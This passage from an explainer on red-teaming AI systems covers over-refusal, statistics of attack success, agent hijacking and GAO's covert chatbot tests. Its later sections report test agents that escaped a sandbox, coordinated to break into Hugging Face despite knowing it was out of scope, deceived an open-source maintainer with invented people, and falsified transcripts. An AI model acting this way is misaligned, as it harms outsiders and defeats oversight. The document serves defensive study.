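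A model that refused all 1,849 prompts would score a perfect 0% but be useless to network defenders. Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Most people who ask an AI model for security help are developers, students or defenders, and they need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A port scanner, for instance, finds the ports on a network that accept connections, whether the person running it wants to close them or break in through them. Refusing to explain one stops few criminals, because they can use the open-weight model instead.

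Model safeguards have already hindered the response to a real attack. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was attacked in 2026, its security team tried to use a commercial model to analyse the attack logs. According to the security company ThreatDown, the model's safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish the responders from attackers. The team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the logs in-house. A defender without such a model ready would have lost time during the attack.

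Scale's testers look for this kind of failure by writing each topic in four versions and checking that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Scale Labs has also collected 2,390 real interactions from a US student network-defence competition to measure how often models refuse authorised defenders. Requests like these belong in every retest, because the easiest way to stop a model giving dangerous answers is to make it refuse more requests of every kind.

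### The finding record, repair and retest

Whoever repairs a fault has to be able to reproduce it. Because a model's replies vary, the record must include the settings and the number of attempts as well as the attack that worked. An entry from the invented bank exercise might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Assistant build 0.9, with the model of 3 March and refund tool 1.2 |
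| Settings | Staging copy, normal filters on, temperature (which controls how much the replies vary) at 0.7 |
| Access | One test customer's account at the public endpoint |
| Input | Full conversation, kept in a restricted folder; the customer demands a refund of a fee the bank never charged |
| Output | Full reply, the request to the refund tool and the ledger entry |
| Attempts | 6 improper refunds in 20 separate conversations |
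| Judge | A script that reads the test ledger; a tester checked all 20 results |
| Impact | Any customer could take up to £200 at a time |
| Weakness | The tool does not check that the customer paid the fee |
| Severity and owner | Critical; the payments team must fix it before release |

The record shows that the model requested a refund in six conversations and the tool paid all six, so the payments team should add the missing ledger check. If a language model had judged the results, the record would also need that model's exact name and version and the count for each label. These are two of the eight items that Bin Safi wants researchers to publish with any jailbreak rate.

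The testers should report a critical finding the same day, without waiting for the final report. In that report, they can describe the attack in general terms for managers and share the working input only with the few people who need it to fix the problem.

At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product's engineers design the fixes. This lets the testers attack fixes they did not design. It also means a finding can go unaddressed for months unless the record names someone responsible for it.

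In the retest, the red team first repeats the original attack on the new version, using the same settings and number of attempts. It then tries variations, in case the engineers blocked one wording without fixing the weakness. Finally, it tests that legitimate use still works. At the bank, it would check that a customer who actually paid the fee still gets a refund.

Repairs can create new faults, so one round is seldom enough. Microsoft's developers put its Phi-3 language models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, known as break-fix cycles. Bullwinkel and colleagues want such cycles to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it, at which point the owner can reasonably stop. They don't expect the cycles to make a system unbreakable.

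### Internal, contracted and public teams

An owner can use its own staff, hire outsiders or invite the public. Each arrangement gives up something that another provides.

| | Internal team | Contracted outsiders | Public exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can include code, logs and unreleased versions | Whatever the contract allows | Usually a test interface |
| Independence | Weakest, since the owner employs the testers | Stronger, though the client pays and sets the scope | Strongest in who takes part, though organisers still set the tasks |
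| Expertise | Deep knowledge of the product | Specialists for a particular job | Many languages and occupations, with uneven technical skill |
| Confidentiality | Easiest to keep | Depends on the contract and the outsiders' own security | Hardest to keep |

The argument for involving the public is that a company's own staff may not know what they are missing. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) discusses the criticism that internal testers know too much about the product, are too alike, and rely on the developer's list of harms when users might draw up a different one. The paper describes three exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised with public bodies in late 2024.

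The first exercise, part of a NIST pilot, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models online, trying to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. The organisers then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for the second exercise, held over three days at a security conference, where two teams attacked office software from four companies. These testers also assessed whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was useful as a guide to red teaming. The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

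Kennedy and colleagues conclude that public exercises produce meaningful results, can work in other countries, and give smaller companies testing they might not manage alone. The Singapore exercise also produced data for new benchmarks. However, the paper does not report how many faults the participants found or compare them with an internal team testing the same models, and several of its authors worked for Humane Intelligence. It shows that hundreds of strangers can take part in an organised test. It is plausible but unproven that they find faults employees miss, and the argument is strongest for harms that depend on language and culture.

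The best choice of testers depends on what the owner wants to test. The bank would use its own staff for the refund tool, because they can read the code, and might hire specialists to try to reach the weights. It could ask some customers to try the assistant with invented accounts, which might reveal misunderstandings that its engineers would not have. It should not invite the public to attack anything that holds real letters or the weights.

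### Testers' exposure to disturbing material

Red teamers may have to read a lot of violent, sexual or hateful text, and sometimes write it. Microsoft's testers played people who were depressed or intended self-harm in long conversations with a chatbot, to test how it treats people in distress. Bullwinkel and colleagues say organisations need procedures that let testers step away, and resources to support their mental health.

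The owner should settle these arrangements along with the scope, before anyone sees the material. Testers should be able to decline a subject without giving a reason, and the schedule should leave time for someone else to take over. Software can sort outputs so that fewer people read the worst ones, although it also generates far more of them. People who grade answers to check judge models should receive the same care. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, hired labellers graded 4,272 of the answers.

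Volunteers in a public exercise have no employer to support them afterwards if the material distresses them. The NIST pilot tested only for bad recipes, faulty travel plans and film spoilers, which suited an event that any adult could join from home. Organisers who want volunteers to test for more disturbing content should warn them what they will see and have support available on the day.

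## What can a red-team result show?

A finding like the bank's improper refund can support three separate claims: that the failure is possible, that it happens at a certain rate, and that it causes real harm. People often treat evidence for the first as proof of all three.

If testers can reproduce a single success, they have shown that the failure is possible in the version and settings they tested, however many later attempts fail. To estimate how often an attack succeeds, they have to count both attempts and successes. The invented bank record listed six improper refunds in 20 conversations, an attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the failure) of 30%. With only 20 attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. The rate also applies only to one attack on one build of the assistant, so it is not the chance that any given customer will cheat the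 bank.

Harm depends on what happens after the model replies. In live use, the bank would have lost money only because the refund tool paid without checking the ledger. The harm from dangerous advice depends on how much more it helps someone do than a search engine or a library would.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

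1 − (1 − p)^k.

A failure that looks rare in a test can become likely when an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

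Testers who fail in all n attempts can't conclude that p is zero, but they can calculate a 95% upper bound on it by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The solution is the largest p that would still give n failures in a row at least 5% of the time. For large n, it is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 attempts without a success, the upper bound is about 1%.

A team could run 300 attempts, see no failures, and still be unable to rule out a success rate of about 1%, which would give an attacker with 100 tries a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To support a claim that a failure happens less than once in a million attempts, the team would need about three million attempts without one.

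Both formulas give misleading results when the attempts are related. Three hundred rewordings of one trick may all fail because the same filter catches them. If the rewordings always succeed or fail together, they count as a single attempt, and the upper bound after one failed attempt is 95%. The same problem arises when a tester sends an identical prompt 300 times to a model whose settings make its replies nearly identical.

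These estimates also mislead when attackers adapt. A person who reads a refusal and changes approach may have a better chance on the tenth try than on the first, and may find a method the testers never used. The 3/n bound covers only the kind of attack the team tried. The estimates can instead overstate the risk when an operator suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, because an attacker may never reach 100 attempts.

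Finally, the formulas depend on counting successes correctly. In Bin Safi's comparison, the judge model that classified none of 900 responses as compliant would give an upper bound of about 0.3%, while a larger judge's count gives a rate of 20%.

### What new attacks did to an 11% success rate

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, measured adaptation in an experiment on agent hijacking, a prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. It published the results in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute.

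The model was Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024 and at the time among the best at resisting such attacks. CAISI tested it in AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and while doing it the agent finds material containing hidden instructions for a malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

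The strongest attack already in the framework worked 11% of the time. CAISI then organised a red-team exercise with the UK AI Security Institute to devise attacks for this model. The testers developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and measured them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time.

The new attacks' success on the held-back tasks shows that the testers had not merely tuned their wording to a few examples. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the particular system. All the tests used the same model. The 11% figure correctly measured how well the older attacks worked, but it was a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

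The upgraded model resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor. A developer could truthfully have announced a large improvement, and a customer could easily have concluded from this that hijacking was nearly solved.

CAISI also measured the effect of repeated attempts. Across five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt each. The average rose to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. With a 57% success rate, the formula for independent attempts would predict almost exactly 100%, since the probability of 25 failures in a row would be below one in a billion. Some combinations of task and attack probably work almost every time and others almost never, so repetition helps mainly with those in between. An average success rate should be used in the formula only if the cases being averaged have similar success rates.

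The average also hides large differences in harm. The mildest of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while the most elaborate was to steal a user's files and demand a ransom for them. Stealing the files had a low success rate, but CAISI still considers it serious enough to defend against. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program often worked and could enable further attacks, so an owner would want to address it first.

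The experiment took place in a simulation, so it shows that the attacks can work and how often they did under test conditions, but not that they harmed anyone. The model is also more than two years old, so 81% is not a reliable estimate of the success rate against current agents. In a follow-up about a year later, NIST reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek remained more vulnerable than leading US ones. This only ranks the models, and the leading ones could still fail often enough to matter. The size of the jump in the success rate is the more durable result, and it gives buyers a reason to ask whether a reported rate comes from old attacks or from attacks designed for the model being tested.

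### The GAO's covert test of four chatbots

In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, published *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. The report covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms according to usage statistics. Investigators got information from each that could help someone plan a serious attack. This is strong evidence that the platforms can give out such information and very weak evidence of how often they do. The developers did not know about the test, so strictly speaking it wasn't red teaming, but its results raise the same problems of interpretation.

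GAO reported that it chose two scenarios after talking to experts, one threatening mass casualties and the other economic damage, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. As Brinsa recounts in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), the investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts based on material from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. When all of these prompts failed, they improvised, using what GAO calls common techniques for getting around safeguards. Each test would end when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four platforms produced such information in under 12 working hours.

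GAO withheld the prompts, the techniques and the details of the plans, and labelled the platforms A to D without naming them. This was sensible because a full account would have shown readers how to repeat the exercise, but it means outsiders cannot check the work or use it to choose the safest product.

Investigators ran the test once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). At the 95% level used earlier, one success in one test is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 5% to 100%. Depending on their skill, a different investigator might have finished in an hour or given up. Random assignment stopped GAO from choosing an easy scenario for a particular company, but GAO can't use a single run on each platform to separate a platform's weakness from the scenario's difficulty or the investigator's luck.

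GAO went further than most chatbot tests in assessing harm. Its staff consulted specialists and visited locations to check whether the information was accurate. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that during the visits staff found a mistake about the surroundings in one case and an obstacle in another. GAO still judged all four plans viable, meaning that a person could probably carry them out. According to Brinsa, GAO could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

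It is harder to tell how much the chatbots added. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but sees a danger in how quickly the platforms assembled it, in hours instead of weeks or months. That is plausible, but all four tests used a chatbot. Measuring the time saved would have required a comparison group that tried to plan the same thing without one.

Cases of actual misuse help a little. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that people have already used chatbots to prepare real attacks. But this doesn't establish that the chatbots made the difference, and sometimes they clearly did not. ABC News mentions a leading AI company's disclosure that users in Yemen tried to build missiles with its model's help and failed.

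### How the developers answered

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the spring. Google pointed out that the tests involved earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. According to Mascaro, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, and said it took the finding seriously but could not verify the results. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic also objected to the way GAO compared the models.

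Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. That failure rate sounds reassuring compared with GAO's conclusion that the platform had helped to plan an attack.

Both can be true, because an attacker needs only the few harmful replies that supply what is missing. A plan can also emerge from answers that are each acceptable alone, which is why Scale AI's graders score whole conversations. For this kind of misuse, the rate that matters is the share of sustained efforts that end with something dangerous. OpenAI's figure doesn't measure that share, and one test per platform is too few to estimate it.

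Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology and cybersecurity audits, described a similar exchange with a company that FedScoop does not name. The company had sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused, and a third were redirected towards something safer. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they were after.

The safeguards did block the prewritten prompts on every platform, which might have stopped a less persistent person. After the testing, one company suspended the covert account and two others deleted parts of the chat history, though Brinsa notes that GAO could not tell whether these deletions were deliberate. Suspending an account after the user has obtained the useful answers may help the police, but the user still has those answers.

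The companies' claims of improvement can be tested. GAO still has its prompts and could run each one several times on the current versions, using new investigators who are free to improvise, without publishing the conversations. Until someone does this, the public has only a result for products that have since changed and four assurances that the new versions are better.

### Is red teaming security theater?

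"Security theater" is the security writer Bruce Schneier's phrase for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues applied it to AI in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), a review of industry cases and research papers. They found that red-teaming exercises often had a vague purpose and differed in what they tested, who did the testing, what resources the testers had, and which decisions the results informed. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but argue that offering it as a remedy for every risk verges on security theater.

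The arithmetic strengthens their charge. A company that wants a clean result can run 300 attacks that its model already resists and truthfully announce that none succeeded. It can also test the model without its tools, as in the test of the bank's assistant, or give the testers only an afternoon. The announcement would read much like one based on months of work by people who designed new attacks.

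A bad result doesn't necessarily change anything either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. If nobody has decided in advance what attack success rate would delay a release, managers under commercial pressure can call almost any number acceptable.

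Defenders of red teaming reply that these are faults in how companies use it, and that disclosed methods, retests and consequences for ignoring findings would correct them. Disclosed methods let a reader see whether a clean result came from three old attacks or 300 new ones. A retest shows whether a repair worked. Consequences, such as a delayed launch or a tool that stays switched off, give the company something to lose if it ignores a finding.

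There are small-scale examples of each. CAISI released its improvements to AgentDojo as open source, so other researchers can use the same scenarios and look for mistakes. Microsoft's break-fix cycles for Phi-3 included retests. Its finding about the video service led to a repair, and would have been just as useful if the company had kept it private.

The charge is therefore right about red teaming as public reassurance, because a customer or legislator who hears only that testing took place learns very little. It is largely wrong about red teaming as a way of finding faults, since an owner who fixes what the testers find gains something whether or not outsiders can check.

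Companies that publish attack success rates have a reason to choose tests that keep the rates low. This would be harder if outside testers devised some of the attacks and companies reported the success rate of the strongest attack alongside the average. CAISI's results would have looked very different if its staff had reported only the 11%.

### Voluntary federal tests and what outsiders can verify

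Government testers could provide the independence that company tests lack, if the public can find out what they did. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would give government scientists new models before release to check for security flaws. The page with the details then disappeared. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that the link first produced an error message and later redirected to the website of CAISI, which is responsible for the tests. The reason was unclear. The deletion removed one of the few public descriptions of the arrangement, though it doesn't show that the testing stopped or that anyone was hiding a bad result.

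President Trump then signed an executive order to set up a wider framework, under which the federal government would have up to a month before release to vet the most advanced models for national-security risks. Developers would take part voluntarily (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

Under a voluntary and confidential scheme, if the government publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether a company that released a model declined the test, passed it, or failed it and released the model anyway. A month of testing is also short compared with the time attackers will have once the model is public, so even if the government published a pass, it would need to report how many attempts the testers made and what kinds of attack they tried.

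There are decent arguments for keeping some of this secret. Companies may be more willing to hand over unreleased models if they trust the government not to expose their weaknesses to competitors. Detailed results could include working attacks, and tests of national-security risks may draw on classified knowledge.

Secrecy can also keep the public from learning what a test found, as another case in Finley shows. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in the government's own systems, so the AI was the tester's tool rather than the target. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official said that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but had not necessarily been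 able to exploit them in that time. These are very different results, and because the NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment, the public could not tell which account was right.

Much of what outsiders need would be of little use to an attacker. For each model, the government could publish the version tested, the test dates, the testers' level of access, the broad kinds of harm they looked for, the number of attempts, how they judged success, and how many serious findings remained after a retest. It could keep the prompts and outputs restricted. An independent body would still have to confirm that the summary matched the restricted record. GAO is an obvious candidate, since it usually examines what government agencies do. Its covert test of commercial chatbots was a departure from that work.

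## How can a test be kept from harming outsiders?

In the earlier example, the bank and its red team agreed to leave real customers, real money and the cloud supplier's systems alone. Human testers generally keep to such an agreement because they understand it and could lose their jobs or face prosecution for breaking it. An AI agent under test is not a party to the agreement and faces no such penalty. It may receive the scope as a few sentences in its instructions, and the testers may not yet know whether it follows instructions when a task goes badly.

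In July 2026, agents attacked outsiders during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body separate from Japan AISI. OpenAI's instructions to its agents ruled out the attack, while AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone. Testers should give an agent written limits, but they also need controls that work even if the agent ignores them.

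### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are the limits, permissions, contacts and stop conditions that testers must follow. They begin with a list of the machines, accounts and addresses that the testers may attack. The owner can give permission only for what it controls, so the bank would need its cloud supplier's consent before testing the supplier's systems. Anything missing from the list is off limits, even if the agent can reach it.

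Test accounts and synthetic data limit the damage from mistakes. If the bank fills its document store with invented letters, an agent that leaks one harms nobody. The test passwords should not give access to anything outside the exercise, because an agent may try them wherever they might work.

Network isolation enforces the list of targets by blocking connections to everything else. Before the run starts, testers can install the software an agent will need, so it has no reason to go online. They should also keep simultaneous runs apart, since agents can use a shared service to pass messages.

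Spending and time limits cap the computing power, money and hours each run may use, and the number of agents running at once. With a large budget, an agent that can't solve its task may spend days looking for a way around the rules.

Live supervision means that a person, or a monitoring program that can alert a person, follows the test as it runs. The supervisor needs a stop procedure that lists the events that end the test without discussion, the people who can cut the connection and cancel passwords, and the person who must approve a restart. Testers should know in advance how to reach suppliers and anyone else the test might affect, so that those people can protect themselves quickly.

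### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. The agents could install software from an internal package store. OpenAI had left off some safeguards that its public products use, to measure the models' full abilities.

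Each agent was also instructed to attack its target only through one specified vulnerability, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models.

The package store was the weak point because many runs shared it. Agents used it to exchange messages, and flaws in its software let them reach the internet. They found exposed login details for Hugging Face online and used them to break into the company's systems. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

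METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. The agents on the board sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

The design of the test contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had found a shortcut to the flags but expected a grader to reject any flag obtained with it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grader worked. But OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent had found its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

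The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the boundary. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another described the attack as out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. Some agents refused to join. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that tried to.

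OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. In late May, a team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it could continue. After the agents' traffic brought down the package store on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident had not understood the significance of the message board.

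Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, the day after an alert about its own systems.

OpenAI had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It has also tightened network isolation and is writing clearer rules about who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can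 confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

METR's report is the best outside evidence about the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. METR says it marked every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Its three investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

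The incident is strong evidence that agents can recognise a boundary, cross it and help each other do so, but it is a poor guide to how often a released product would behave this way. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

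AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to attack simulated networks. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people outside the simulated network.

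In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

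On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By then, about three days had passed since the agents' activity started on 25 July. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that detection after an incident would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

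AISI worked with GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI now requires a justification for internet access, and it is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. It is also checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route, because faulty instructions had made some tasks appear impossible, but some agents misbehaved even when the instructions were correct.

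Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this rate isn't reliable because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left. AISI also can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Still, the incident shows that the behaviour is possible and isn't confined to one developer's models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day.

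### Realism against containment

A sealed simulation protects outsiders, but it can miss behaviour that a live network would reveal. AISI's simulated network had no project maintainer to deceive, so if the agents had been unable to leave it, AISI might not have learned that one of them would invent people to get its code approved. A test without internet access may also underestimate what a model could do for a real attacker.

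But the maintainer had not agreed to take part in a government experiment. An owner may put its own systems at risk to get a better measurement, but not outsiders.

The conflict was also smaller in these two cases than it appears. OpenAI never intended to give its agents internet access, so a separate package store for each run would not have made the test less realistic. AISI's agents needed to download tools, but they could have done so through a connection that let them read approved sites but not post or send anything.

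Testers can study deception by adding invented projects to the simulation and having colleagues play the maintainers. An agent might notice the pretence and behave better than it would elsewhere, so good behaviour in such a test is only weak reassurance. But if the agent deceives the colleagues, the testers learn something important without involving outsiders.

Live access is easiest to justify when everyone the agent can reach has consented and the model's normal safeguards are on. Testers need stronger containment if they remove the safeguards, because the agent can then do more harm. They should also attack the containment before relying on it. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents still escaped through previously unknown flaws.

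### California's lawsuit

OpenAI accepts that its agents broke into Hugging Face. The dispute is over how far the company is to blame. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his allegations that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, which made it a public nuisance under state law, and that its safety promises were deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Alabama had already opened its own investigation, according to *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

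An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general.

OpenAI's own timeline gives Bonta's claim some support. Before testing resumed on 7 July, staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, use a message board and take over the package store. More trouble of that kind was foreseeable, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it should have responded faster to some early signals. It is less clear that anyone should have expected hundreds of agents to break into another company.

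AISI's experience supports OpenAI's point that the problem is wider than one company, but it is a weak defence because other testers' mistakes don't explain why OpenAI let its own runs continue after the June alert. AISI was slow too, since its agents began attacking outsiders four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its incident. The court has yet to decide whether OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance and whether its promises were deceptive.

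### A pre-test checklist

The systems that hold a test's answers and results also need protection. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only in small trials. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, which could spoil those questions for future tests.

Before starting an agent, the testers should:

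- Check that it can solve the task by the intended route, and let it stop and report a task that seems impossible.
- Tell it which targets it may attack, and that it must not contact or deceive anyone else.
- Block all other connections, and try to break out through any service that several runs share.
- Use invented data, and passwords that open nothing outside the test.
- Cap the hours, the spending and the number of agents.
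- Turn on monitoring that can interrupt the run, and name the person on duty.
- Agree that unexplained internet access or contact between agents ends the test, and that nobody restarts it until they understand the cause.
- Keep answers, grading code and the master logs where the agent can't read or change them, and ask anyone who hosts copies to do the same.
- Have contact details ready for every supplier and platform that the agent might reach.

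## What does zero trust require around models, data and agents?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a shared package store inside OpenAI's network. Traditional networks have many such weak points, because a firewall protects the outer edge while machines inside it accept each other's requests with few checks. An intruder who steals one employee's password can then move from machine to machine until they find something valuable, a technique called lateral movement.

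Zero trust moves access checks from the edge of the network to each resource that needs protection. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the idea in 2004, and John Kindervag later named it while at the research company Forrester. The standard description is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST Special Publication 800-207.

### The principles and one access decision

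Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets, which they describe as ideals that an organisation may not fully reach:

1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect.
2. Secure all communication, including traffic inside the organisation's own network.
3. Grant access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. Base each decision on current evidence about the user, the software, the device and the circumstances.
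5. Monitor the security of every device, and trust none automatically.
6. Authenticate and authorise before granting access, and keep reassessing afterwards.
7. Collect information about devices, traffic and requests, and use it to improve the rules.

Suppose an engineer at the bank wants to open the folder of support-call transcripts. The request goes to a policy enforcement point, a gateway that controls every connection to the folder. The gateway consults a policy engine, which checks who is asking, how they proved their identity, and whether their laptop has current software and no known vulnerabilities. It may also consider the folder's sensitivity, the engineer's location and any unusual behaviour, which are all among the criteria in NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023).

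The policy engine logs its decision. If it approves the request, a second component, the policy administrator, creates a credential for this session and tells the gateway to open the connection. The gateway monitors the connection and closes it if the policy engine withdraws its approval, for example because the laptop starts to show signs of infection.

Zero trust still requires some trust, because otherwise nobody could open the folder. According to Rose and colleagues, trust is "never granted implicitly but must be continually evaluated". The bank trusts the engineer with one folder for a limited time. It also has to trust its policy engine and the people who write the rules.

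Rose and colleagues compare the remaining trust to the area past airport security, where passengers mix freely near the gates. Everyone there has the same level of trust, whatever they do next. Zero trust makes this area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to the aircraft, but some of it always remains.

### From training data to retrieved documents

The bank needs to know where each item of training data came from and whether anyone has changed it. It can record the source of every batch of transcripts, the person who approved it, and a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does). The training job then rejects any batch that doesn't match its recorded hash. This catches tampering after approval, but not a poisoned transcript that somebody approved by mistake, so people still need to inspect samples.

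The model file needs similar checks because the bank downloaded it from strangers. A digital signature shows that the file came from whoever holds the signing key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. It doesn't show that the model is safe, because a developer can unknowingly sign a model that contains a backdoor. A provenance record, which lists the data, code and earlier models used to make the model, helps investigators trace such a fault.

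Opening the file can also be dangerous, because some older model formats can run code as they load. The bank should prefer formats that store only numbers and open anything else on an isolated machine. The order of the checks also matters. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to read a downloaded project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a command planted in the settings could run before the question appeared. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic now delays reading such settings until the user has agreed.

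A training pipeline is the series of automated jobs that turns raw transcripts into a running model. If one account runs every job, anyone who steals that account can alter the data, train a tampered model and release it to customers. The bank can use separate accounts so that one job cleans transcripts, another reads approved batches and produces weights, and a third releases weights only after an employee has signed them. No job should be able to edit the logs of its own work.

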